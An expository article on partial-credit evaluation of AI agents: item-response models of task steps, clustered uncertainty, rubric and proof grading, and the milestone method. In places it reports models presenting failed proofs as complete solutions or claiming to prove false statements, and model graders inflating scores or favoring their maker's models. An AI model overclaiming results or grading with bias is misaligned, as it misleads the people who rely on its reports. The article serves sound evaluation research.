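*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) relates estimated difficulty to human time. It uses a slightly richer statistical model, σ(*a*(θ − δ)), in which *a* measures how sharply a task separates strong AI models from weak ones. Across METR's tasks, difficulty rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. This is decent evidence that time and model failures measure something in common, but a good fit over tasks that range from seconds to many hours is little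 evidence of the relative difficulty of two steps that take 10 and 20 minutes.

This approach can't reliably estimate the difficulty of steps that no agent has passed, which is a weakness for unsolved tasks. Liu and colleagues excluded the hacking challenges in Cybench that no model had solved for the same reason. Suppose an agent of ability 2 reaches a step 20 times and fails every time. By the earlier calculation for straight failures, its chance of passing could still be as high as 14%, so the step's difficulty is probably at least 3.8. But it could just as well be 5 or 50. Later steps have no results because no agent has reached them. Model results can therefore put the early steps on a good scale, but they give only a lower limit for the step that blocks every agent.

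### Steps that must come in order

In many tasks, an agent can attempt a step only after completing the one before. The *sequential model* describes this case. Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, illustrates it with the problem (√49 − 9)³. A student has to find that √49 is 7, then that 7 − 9 is −2, and only then can cube −2 to get −8. The Rasch model applies to each step, given that the student has reached it. The chance of completing at least *k* steps is therefore a product:

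P(at least *k* steps) = σ(θ − δ₁) × σ(θ − δ₂) × … × σ(θ − δₖ)

The average of these chances over all the steps is the expected share of steps completed.

Suppose a task has three steps of difficulty −1, 0 and 3. An agent of ability 1 passes them with probabilities of 88%, 73% and 12%. Its chances of completing at least one, two and three steps are 88%, 64% and 8%, so it completes 53% of the steps on average and the whole task in 8% of runs. If its ability rises to 2, its probabilities of passing the individual steps rise to 95%, 88% and 27%. It then completes 67% of the steps on average and the whole task in 23% of runs.

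If the hard step comes first, the difficulties are 3, −1 and 0. The chance of full success stays the same, because the order of the factors doesn't affect their product, but partial credit changes considerably.

| Ability | Full success | Expected share, hard step last | Expected share, hard step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 37% | 3% |
| 1 | 8% | 53% | 10% |
| 2 | 23% | 67% | 25% |
| 3 | 47% | 80% | 49% |

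An agent of ability 0 gets more than a third of the credit when the hard step comes last, but it almost never finishes. If the hard step comes first, the share of steps completed is hardly more informative than the pass/fail score. At ability 1, 88% of runs then score zero, 8% score full marks and only 4% land in between. A difference in average partial credit between two benchmarks may therefore mostly reflect where their designers put the hard step.

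The same partial score can also imply different abilities. If a run completes two steps and fails the third, the best-fitting ability is about 1.7 when the step difficulties are −1, 0 and 3. It is only about 0.4 when the third step has difficulty 0, because failing an easy step is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

### Steps that can come in any order

The sequential model suits the egg task in AgentBoard, where the agent has to open the fridge before it can take out an egg. It doesn't suit a task whose checkpoints agents can meet in several orders, such as adding three events to a calendar, or one in which they can skip an intermediate result. For those tasks the *partial credit model* is a better choice. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, developed it for answers scored in two or more ordered categories. If *X* is the number of points,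 from 0 to *m*, the model compares each score with the one just below it:

ln[P(*X* = *r*) / P(*X* = *r* − 1)] = θ − δᵣ

Equivalently, P(*X* = *r*) is proportional to exp[(θ − δ₁) + … + (θ − δᵣ)], where the exponential equals 1 for a score of 0.

δ₂ depends on the difficulty of the third step as well as the second, so it can't be read as the difficulty of the second step alone, even though Masters justified the model by imagining a person working through steps in sequence. Verhelst and Verstralen (2008), in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, illustrate this with two mathematics problems that have the same first two steps. The third step is a square root in one version and a very hard integral in the other. Of students with a certain ability, 45% stop after one step in both versions. In the square-root version, 15% stop after two steps and 30% finish, while in the integral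 version almost all of those who complete the second step stop there. The ratio of two-point to one-point scores is therefore 1/3 in the square-root version and about 1 in the integral version. According to the formula, δ₂ is lower by 1.1 units in the integral version, though the second step is exactly the same.

Verhelst and Verstralen prove that the partial credit model still works for the total score on several related subtasks, however the subtasks depend on each other, provided that separate tasks are independent once ability is taken into account. In the calendar task, the agent must create the calendar before it can add any events, and the model can account for this dependence without anyone specifying it. However, the model's parameters then no longer identify the hard step. The sequential model is better for finding where agents get stuck, if the task's structure allows it.

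The partial credit model does not give points more weight for being harder to earn. Its score is the plain sum of points, as *Microstate Response Model* (2026) sets out. An extension called the generalised partial credit model uses a weighted sum, but the weights depend on how sharply each task separates strong from weak test-takers, not on difficulty. Difficulty affects how much ability a given total implies. So if all agents attempt the same tasks and the partial credit model fits, equal weights are good enough for ranking them, though equal differences in total don't necessarily mean equal differences in ability.

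Psychometric fits to AI agents have mostly used pass/fail results. Kwa and colleagues converted even continuous scores to passes and failures, using a threshold chosen to represent human performance. Liu and colleagues came closer to fitting partial credit. For 38 machine-learning competitions, they recorded whether the agent produced a valid entry, beat the median competitor and won a medal. The fit put a valid entry at a much shorter human time than either of the other results, as one would expect. But they treated the three results as separate tasks, though an agent can't win a medal without a valid entry. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a model with the same step-by-step structure as the sequential model, but it predicts an agent's first decision to make a claim instead of deferring, not the completion of a milestone. So there is still little direct evidence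 on how well either model describes agents' partial scores.

### Thirty steps are not thirty tasks

Splitting a task into 30 steps gives an evaluator 30 results, but not the precision of 30 tasks. If the agent fails step 4 of a strict sequence, steps 5 to 30 also score zero, but those zeros add no evidence. Steps that an agent can attempt separately may still depend on the same misunderstood instruction or unfamiliar file format. Statisticians call this *local dependence*, meaning that the results remain related after accounting for the agent's ability and the steps' difficulty.

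By a standard approximation, *n* results with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent results. With a correlation of only 0.1, 30 steps carry about as much information as eight independent ones. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, measured a correlation of 0.48 between repeated runs of the same task. If the steps of a task were that closely correlated, 30 of them would carry about as much information as two independent steps.

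Dependence isn't always large. *OpenGameEval* (2026) has 84 programming tasks that share 11 game worlds, and found practically no correlation in success between tasks in the same world. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checked sets of separate questions and found that the correlations left after accounting for ability and difficulty averaged close to zero. But both results concern separate tasks or questions, and steps within one run have much more opportunity to affect each other. It is better to measure the dependence than to assume a value.

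The usual remedy is to calculate uncertainty from whole tasks. ClawsBench does this by resampling, and the same procedure works for partial credit:

1. Calculate the agent's average score on each task over all its runs, which gives one number per task.
2. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the numbers for the tasks drawn.
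4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

Suppose an agent reaches half of the checkpoints in a benchmark of 10 tasks with 30 steps each, and its task scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of its average score is about 0.3/√10, or 9.5 percentage points. Treating the 300 steps as independent would give 2.9 points, which would make many differences between agents look convincing when they could easily be due to chance.

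Repeated runs don't solve this problem. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, treating all 400 runs as independent made the standard error 2.9 times too small. More runs improve the estimate for each task but don't show how an agent would do on tasks outside the benchmark. When tasks come in groups, Kwa and colleagues resample the groups, then the tasks within them, then the runs. OpenGameEval compares two agents by resampling the differences between their scores on each task, so each resample uses the same tasks for both.

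A formula can replace resampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which grow as results within a group become more alike. These can be unreliable when there are few tasks, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate did better. Resampling can also be unreliable on small benchmarks, and it can't show the uncertainty in a completion rate of zero, because every resample of zeros also averages zero.

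If the benchmark is a single long task, the evaluator can resample only runs, and the resulting interval describes how well the agent does on that task. This may be enough if the task is the exact operation the evaluator is worried about, but the interval does not measure how the agent would do on a similar one.

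## Grading unfinished proofs, research and other open-ended work

A program can check most of the checkpoints described so far, such as whether a table has the right dates. A half-finished proof or research project offers few checkpoints like this, so a person or a language model has to read the work and judge how much of it is right. Graders usually follow a *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, for giving credit. But even a good rubric doesn't help much if the grader can't tell a sound argument from one that only looks sound.

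### A tree of criteria for a research paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper and writes all the code itself, without access to the original code or the rubric. The evaluators then run the agent's code on a fresh computer, which helps them tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

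Each rubric is a tree. The top node is the whole task of reproducing the paper's main contributions, and each contribution has its own branch below it. The branches divide until each final node, or *leaf*, is a single requirement that an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. Each leaf scores 1 or 0, and every other node's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it.

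Suppose a paper's contributions are a new training method, with weight 3, and a comparison with older methods, with weight 1. The training branch has two equally weighted leaves and the agent satisfies one, so the branch scores 0.5. The comparison branch has ten equally weighted leaves and the agent satisfies eight, so it scores 0.8. The total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8) / 4, or about 0.58. Counting all leaves equally would give 9/12, or 0.75.

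In a rubric tree, splitting a branch more finely doesn't change its share of the total. This matters because 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves in one rubric cover only whether some experiment has run. But the weights represent importance rather than difficulty, so a bottleneck step can still have little weight.

Each leaf requires one of three things: that the code looks correct, that an experiment has run, or that a result matches the paper's. Matching results would be enough to establish success, but Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give partial credit. Scores for code alone were a poor guide to scores on the full rubric. OpenAI's o1 averaged 43.4% when they graded only its code and 24.4% on the full rubric, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.48.

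Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. Grading a single attempt by hand can take tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to grade each leaf separately. This cost about $66 per attempt, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert. To test the model grader, they graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the results leaf by leaf. The model agreed with the human grades on 83% of leaves, compared with 48% for random guessing. Its F1 score, which reflects both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected leaves, was also 0.83.

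The effect of misgrading one leaf in six on the total score depends on which way the errors go. If the grader failed 17% of the leaves that should pass and passed 17% of those that should fail, an attempt that deserved 5% would score about 20%. The real errors can't be that evenly spread, because the weakest agent averaged only 2.6%. It is less clear how accurate the grader would be if an agent tried to fool it, and Starace and colleagues could not rule out loopholes.

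The best agent in the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. A score of 50% on such a rubric would therefore have been better than the experts' result, even though it may suggest that only half the work was done.

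### Marks out of seven

Mathematical olympiads have long given partial credit for unfinished proofs. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems worth seven points each. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested language models on the 2025 problems, starting within hours of their release, and later added newer models for a total of eleven. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four people with olympiad experience marked the proofs, two for each problem. The contest publishes no official solutions, so the team collected solutions from an online forum, checked them and wrote the rubrics.

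The first problem asks for a proof that, for any positive integers *k* and *d*, the digits of *n*^*k* in base 2*n* are all greater than *d* once the odd number *n* is large enough. The rubric divides the seven points as follows:

- 1 point for a formula for each digit
- 3 points for rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to bound
- 2 points for proving the bound
- 1 point for choosing a large enough starting value of *n*, with a proof that *n*^*k* has at most *k* digits.

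Seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 points or less out of 42. The best, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Both earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Almost all of the models' answers were presented as complete solutions.

Petrov and colleagues then had three models grade the same proofs. Each grader received the rubric, a verified solution and an example of correct marking. The table gives the average total scores out of 42 for six of the models that wrote the proofs.

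| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, nearly 22 times what human graders gave them. The inflation was also uneven, which is a bigger problem because raising every total by the same amount would have kept the models in the same order. The highest total from o3-mini went to Alibaba's QwQ, whose proofs the human graders considered nearly worthless. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for a model grader to interpret.

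The marks from o4-mini were closer to the human ones, but they favored models from OpenAI, which made o4-mini. On average it added 8.5 points to the totals of the four OpenAI models and 2.8 to those of the other seven, so using it to compare companies would have been very misleading.

### From a few points to gold medals

Marks on such contests rose quickly. In July 2025, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) cited evaluations in which leading models had fallen short of a bronze medal on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced the same month, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, that a Google DeepMind system had solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points out of 42. The olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs by the same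 criteria as students' work. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as Luong and Lockhart's, noted that OpenAI had already announced the same score on the same five problems.

The gap between these results, which came within a single month, probably reflects differences between the systems more than progress over time. Google DeepMind had trained its system further on mathematical proofs and let it explore many solutions in parallel. The company's 2024 entry is a fairer comparison. It scored 28 points, took two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language. The 2025 system worked in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours.

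By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 98% on that year's USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### When the grader can't solve the problem

*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) describes a paradox in using models as graders. Evaluators most want to grade problems at the limit of what models can do, but a model grader can't solve those problems either. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but in a long written proof a grader may have to notice a single unjustified step among dozens, and a grader that shares the solver's misconception is likely to miss it.

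Their remedy is to give the grader information that the solver doesn't have, such as a reference solution. They tested this on a set of olympiad-level problems of which GPT-4 Turbo had solved only about 10%. Human experts and model graders compared the same 136 pairs of solutions, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. With the reference solution, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the experts', the highest of any grader. Without it, the correlation was 0.34. Small models with the reference solution also did better than any larger model without it.

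The gain is large, but it may not carry over to unfinished proofs. A simple program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60, and only three of the model graders beat it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing the final answer, which doesn't help when the task is to prove a given statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written one of the two solutions in every pair. In a separate test with questions about images, extra information did not reduce a grader's preference for its own answers.

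Choosing the better of two solutions is also easier than deciding how many points each deserves. A grader could give every proof three points too many and still rank them perfectly. This may partly explain why the graders in *Proof or Bluff?* did so badly even when given a verified solution.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) produced 48 proofs by taking correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and planting errors that should lose a chosen number of points. They measured agreement between graders with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The kappa between two human experts was 0.76. Without a rubric or reference solution, the best model reached 0.53 with the human marks. Given both, every model still scored below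 0.70 with ordinary prompting. Some small models did worse with the extra material because they couldn't follow the reference solution and invented content.

The human experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. A one-point difference on a single proof therefore means little, even when people do the marking.

More capable graders have come much closer to human marks. For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team used a jury of three models and took the lowest of their marks, because model graders tend to be generous. If the marks differed too much, the team showed each model the others' assessments and had it mark the proof again before taking the lowest mark. People then reviewed every proof. The table shows the percentage of available points that each grader awarded.

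| Model that wrote the proofs | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 as grader | Claude Opus 4.6 as grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The jury's marks are almost identical to the reviewed ones, but the two are not fully independent because the reviewers could read the model graders' explanations. On two geometry problems, the reviewers assumed that the models had found every relevant flaw. People also had to rewrite most of the rubrics, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had drafted from several reference solutions. Small wording problems still caused many of the disagreements between people and models.

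A bigger limitation is that GPT-5.4, the most accurate grader, could solve nearly the whole contest itself. Its accuracy suggests that models can cheaply mark problems the best models have mastered, but it is much weaker evidence that they can mark problems no model can solve, where partial credit is most useful.

### Checklists built from existing tests

Many agent benchmarks have instructions and a final test for each task but no rubric. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, had a language model write the rubrics afterwards:

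1. People write general rules once, for example that every item on a checklist must quote the task's instructions word for word.
2. A model reads the instructions and the test program for a task and drafts a checklist. It sees no runs and no reference solution.
3. A program rejects any item whose quotation isn't in the instructions or which refers to a test that doesn't exist.
4. A second model reads the log of a run and marks each item as met, not met or undecidable. An agent's claim to have done something doesn't count as evidence.

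The score is the number of items met divided by the number that the second model could decide. In one run, the log supported all nine items, but the saved file failed the official test. Qin and colleagues therefore also calculate a second score that counts the official result as an extra item, which gives this run 9/10 instead of 9/9.

They compared the log-only version of the checklist with a single overall score from the same model. In random pairs of one passing and one failing run, the checklist ranked the passing run higher about 69% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with about 62% for the overall score. The difference is modest, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The checklist also matched 73% of people's preferences between runs of the same task, compared with 61% for the overall score.

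Logs leave out much of the information a grader needs. People who saw only the logs rated passing runs 8.9 out of 10 on average and failing runs 7.9. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the second model could not decide 42% of the items. In 58 of 74 pairs on that benchmark, a successful and an unsuccessful run got the same score.

A checklist built this way also misses whatever the instructions leave out. In the weather station task, the instructions call for monthly rainfall totals but don't mention a faulty clock, so there would be nothing to quote for an item about the clock. The checklist could cover the totals and the file layout, but not the step on which success depends. The method extracts more information from old runs with little effort, but it can't replace someone who knows where the task is hard.

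### Credit for an approach that can't work

One 2025 USAMO problem is a game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a winning strategy, but most of the models argued that Bob wins. Such an argument can be well organised, and much of its algebra may be correct, but further work can't turn it into a solution.

The case against giving credit is that the solver is no closer to a proof. Credit for sensible-looking effort also rewards long, plausible text, which language models produce easily and model graders tend to overrate. The grading instructions in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) accordingly award the single point for partial progress only for substantial progress that the problem's guidelines explicitly mention. First observations, restatements of the problem and unlisted partial results generally earn nothing.

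However, a grader who works from known solutions may wrongly dismiss an unfamiliar approach. Some of MathArena's first rubrics excluded small variations on valid proofs, and the human graders in *Proof or Bluff?* gave points to approaches outside the rubric where they thought it appropriate. On an open problem, nobody knows every approach that could work. A failed attempt may also contain a difficult lemma (an intermediate result) that a later solver can use, or demonstrate a skill that the right approach needs.

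A reasonable compromise is to give credit for results instead of approaches. A useful lemma with a correct proof would earn points even if the rest of the argument fails, but a promising direction with nothing proved would earn none. Evaluators can separately record how skilfully the model worked. Someone still has to decide which lemmas are useful, because a model can prove true statements that don't help solve the problem.

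### Grading without a reference solution

Ospanov and colleagues call writing a good rubric without a reference solution an open problem. Evaluators do have some partial substitutes.

The most reliable check is a formal proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. A formally proved lemma can then serve as a checkpoint even if the main theorem remains unproved, although a person should confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. However, formalising an argument is itself difficult. In the spring 2026 results in *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 produced Lean proofs for 17% of a set of statements from recent research papers, while it answered 74% of a different set of research questions that needed only a final answer. Evaluators who accepted only Lean proofs would probably have missed a lot of progress.

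Graders can also run code to check calculations and search for counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to refute a lemma, which can still be false after holding in a thousand cases. Petrov and colleagues found that models often made the mistake of treating a pattern in small cases as a general rule.

Solvers could help graders by declaring the gaps in their work. The instructions for IMO problems in *MathArena* (2025) ask models to state clearly when they can't prove an intermediate result. But graders can't rely on models to admit this. In another test, the MathArena team altered claims from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 scored 72% for not claiming to have proved the false statements, and the next-best model scored 38%.

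The same trick could test graders. An evaluator who has no reference solution for an open problem can mix in supposed proofs of statements known to be false, or correct proofs of related theorems with errors added. A grader that gives these high marks shouldn't be trusted with the open problem, and even one that catches them may miss a subtler error in an unfamiliar argument.

For an open problem, experts can set easier targets in advance, such as a special case or a weaker bound. Reaching one is a real result even if nobody solves the full problem. But nobody can say what fraction of the full solution it represents, because the remaining steps are unknown.

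## Testing each step from a prepared start and multiplying the results

An evaluator who knows the steps of a task can do more than count how many an agent completes. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the *milestone method* in 2024 to estimate the success rate itself, even when every full run has failed. The evaluator does three things:

1. Divide the task into milestones.
2. Run the agent many times from a prepared start just before each milestone, and record how often it reaches that milestone.
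3. Multiply the success rates.

If *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the success rates on the *n* steps, the estimate is

P(whole task) = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

The figure of 1 in 20 for agent B in the weather station task (0.1 × 0.5) was a product of this kind.

If every solution passes the milestones in order, the chance of finishing equals the chance of reaching the first milestone, times the chance of reaching the second from there, and so on, even if the steps aren't independent. Errors arise when some solutions skip a milestone, or when the prepared start differs from the state the agent would have reached on its own.

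### Why it needs fewer runs

Suppose a task has two steps and an agent passes each 5% of the time, so its true success rate is 0.25%. In 100 full runs, only about five reach the second step, and there is a 78% chance that none succeeds, which would make the estimate zero. If the evaluator instead tests each step 100 times from a prepared start, the chance that either step shows no successes is only about 1%. This uses roughly the same amount of computing, because each test covers only part of the task.

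Simulating both procedures gives a variance about 9.5 times lower for the product. The standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for full runs. Højmark and colleagues offer a general proof that the milestone method has the lower variance. With *N* full runs and a true success rate of *p*, the variance of the estimate is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

With *N* tests of each step, they give the variance of the product as

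*p*² × [(1 − *q*₁)/(*Nq*₁) + … + (1 − *q*ₙ)/(*Nq*ₙ)]

This is a first-order approximation that omits products of the steps' variances. In the two-step example, it gives a variance 10.5 times lower than that of full runs, while the exact formula gives one 9.6 times lower. If each step is tested as many times as the full task is run, the exact variance of the product is also never higher than that of full runs.

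The advantage grows with the number of steps. If the same 0.25% task had four equally hard steps, each with a success rate of about 22%, the variance would be about 27 times lower. Engineers estimate the probability of rare failures in much the same way, with a technique called subset simulation.

Low variance only means that repeated estimates would agree with each other. They could all be wrong by the same amount.

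### Ten tasks that agents could already finish

An evaluator can check the estimates only on tasks that agents complete often enough for full runs to show the true success rate. Højmark and colleagues used ten such tasks and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In one task, the agent repairs a program and uses its output in a mathematical problem. In another, it works out who failed to give a present in a gift exchange. Each step depends on the previous one, which favors the method.

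They ran each task in full 100 times and tested each step 100 times. They scored the full runs twice, once requiring the right answer at every milestone in order and once checking only the final answer. The "upper limit" in the table is the top of the estimate's 97.5% interval.

| Task | Steps | Estimate | Upper limit | Full runs, every milestone required | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
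| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
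| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

When they required every milestone, nine of the ten observed rates fell within the estimate's interval. The exception, the agent script task, is weak evidence of an error because its observed rate comes from one success in 100 runs. A true rate of 0.3% would still give a 26% chance of at least one success.

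When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten estimates were too low. Two of these misses (marathon pace and the Collatz sequence) were small enough to be luck, but others were large. For the volume of freon, the estimate was 56% and the actual rate was 91%. In 33 of the 100 freon runs, the agent gave the right final answer without submitting the right intermediate answers in the right order.

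Agents had found routes that the milestones didn't cover, and the product counts only successes that follow the prescribed route. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in realistic work. A programmer with several bugs to fix can often start with any of them, so a fixed order leaves out many successful runs. Expert best-of-N, which estimates success from the amount of expert help an agent needs, did even worse on the same ten tasks.

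The experiment has two limitations that matter for unsolved tasks. First, nine of the tasks had success rates of at least 20%, which ordinary full runs can measure well enough. Only the agent script task had a success rate low enough for evaluators to need the milestone method. On that task, the estimate was 30 times lower than the observed rate for final answers, although that rate comes from just three successes. Second, in both full runs and tests of single steps, the instructions told agents to submit intermediate results at set points, which revealed part of the route to the solution. Agents without such instructions might follow the milestones less often, and the estimates would then miss more of their successes.

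### Human-written and model-made starts

Someone or something has to produce the work that comes before each step. The DeepMind researchers used human-written solutions, which are available even when no agent has passed the earlier steps and may be the only option for an unsolved task.

A human-written start can make the next step too easy. It is usually correct and well organised, while an agent that has worked through the earlier steps may have left behind misnamed files and half-finished attempts. A human-written start can also reveal the approach, as guiding questions do. If the evaluator of the weather station task provides a readable table and asks the agent to correct its dates, the agent learns that the dates are wrong, which was the hard part.

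But a human-written start can also make the next step too hard. The agent has to understand someone else's work, perhaps in a layout or programming style it would not have chosen, and it has no memory of why that person made the earlier decisions.

Højmark and colleagues used starting points that the agent had produced itself. Each time they tested a step, they randomly picked one of the agent's runs that had passed the previous milestone and let the agent continue from there, with the full transcript and whatever remained of the run's 30-message limit. The agent therefore had to deal with the consequences of its earlier choices, as it would in a full run.

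This works well if many runs pass each step. In the agent script task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first step, so all 100 tests of the second step started from one of those seven solutions, which were poor. When the researchers repeated the second step from a human-written start, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The observed rate, with every milestone required, was 1%. Both ways of preparing the start are defensible, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than 40.

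The standard calculation of uncertainty also treats those 100 tests as independent, though many shared the same start. With only seven starts, the interval was probably much too narrow.

Model-made starts also preserve what the agent learned in earlier steps. Suppose the weather station's folder contains a manual that explains both the obsolete format and the clock. The agent reads it in one run out of ten, and passes both steps if it does and neither if it doesn't, so its true success rate on the two steps together is 10%. From fresh human-written starts, it passes each step 10% of the time, so the product is 1%. But every model-made start for the clock step comes from a run in which the agent read the manual and still has it in its transcript. The agent therefore passes the clock step every time, and multiplying its 10% success rate on the format step by 100% gives the correct 10%.

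Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give the general form of this example in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. Suppose two steps both succeed when a hidden cause is present, which happens with probability *r*, and both fail otherwise. Fresh tests of each step show a success rate of *r*, so multiplying gives *r*², but the true rate of completing both steps is *r*. The estimate is too low by a factor of 1/*r*, which grows as the cause becomes rarer.

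### When every test of every step fails

The method's most striking results come when every test fails. In one of DeepMind's original tasks, which had four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten tests at each milestone. The researchers started by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, then updated on the failures. The resulting upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700.

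Forty failed full runs would have given an upper limit of about 9%. The limit here is more than 200 times lower because the calculation multiplies four small numbers. But if one hidden cause determines the outcome of all four steps, the 40 failed step tests are no more informative than 40 failed full runs, and the true rate could be as high as 9%. None of the 40 tests examined the assumption about how the steps combine, which provides almost all of the reassurance.

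Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the missing condition the *transport assumption*. It requires that the agent's chance of passing a step in a real run, whatever has happened so far, be no higher than its success rate from the prepared start. They point out that testing from prepared starts can't confirm this.

The limit of 1 in 2,700 also applies to a single attempt at the task, and a real agent may try many times. The risk grows with more attempts, and it grows faster if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, with two steps that each have a 5% success rate, makes 20 attempts, each at a single step. Its chance of finishing is about 4% if every failure sends it back to the beginning and 26% if it keeps its progress.

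Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this reasoning to the same 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before they could no longer rule out, with 97.5% confidence, a 1% risk of success. Their simplest calculation gives 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but the limit is only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. A hacker who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the lower limit will often be more relevant.

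### Building on one's own earlier work

Højmark and colleagues mostly found estimates that were too low. Prepared starts can also make estimates too high. In software projects, for example, an agent that works on the same code for a long time has to build on its own mistakes, but a prepared start doesn't contain them.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the development of seven software projects as 98 pieces of work, many of which depend on earlier ones. Agents either started each piece from the project's real code at that point in its history, with all the earlier pieces correctly done, or worked through the whole series and kept whatever code they had written. Scores were above 80% from the clean starts, but the best score in continuous work was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

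These figures are average scores, not success rates, so an evaluator can't multiply them to predict anything. The score for each piece of work combines two quantities. *Recall* is the share of the required tests that the agent gets to pass. *Precision* falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass. If the agent fixes *F* of *R* required tests and breaks *B* others,

recall = *F* / *R*, and precision = (*F* + 1) / (*F* + *B* + 1)

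score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that fixes 16 of 17 required tests but breaks 48 others has a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.26, for a score of 0.41. An average piece of work has about 17 tests to fix and more than 6,000 that must not break. In continuous work, no agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the pieces.

Agents kept their ability to add new features over the series. Precision stopped improving because agents broke existing features faster than they repaired them. One early error could make tests fail in dozens of later tasks, so part of the gap between 80% and 38% may come from the same errors lowering many scores.

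*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates, which makes its results easier to compare with the milestone method. Its dataset has 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains of bugs that affect overlapping code. Seven models attempted every bug twice, once with the earlier bugs in the chain correctly fixed and once on top of their own attempted fixes. On average, they fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from the correct fixes and 36.5% when starting from their own.

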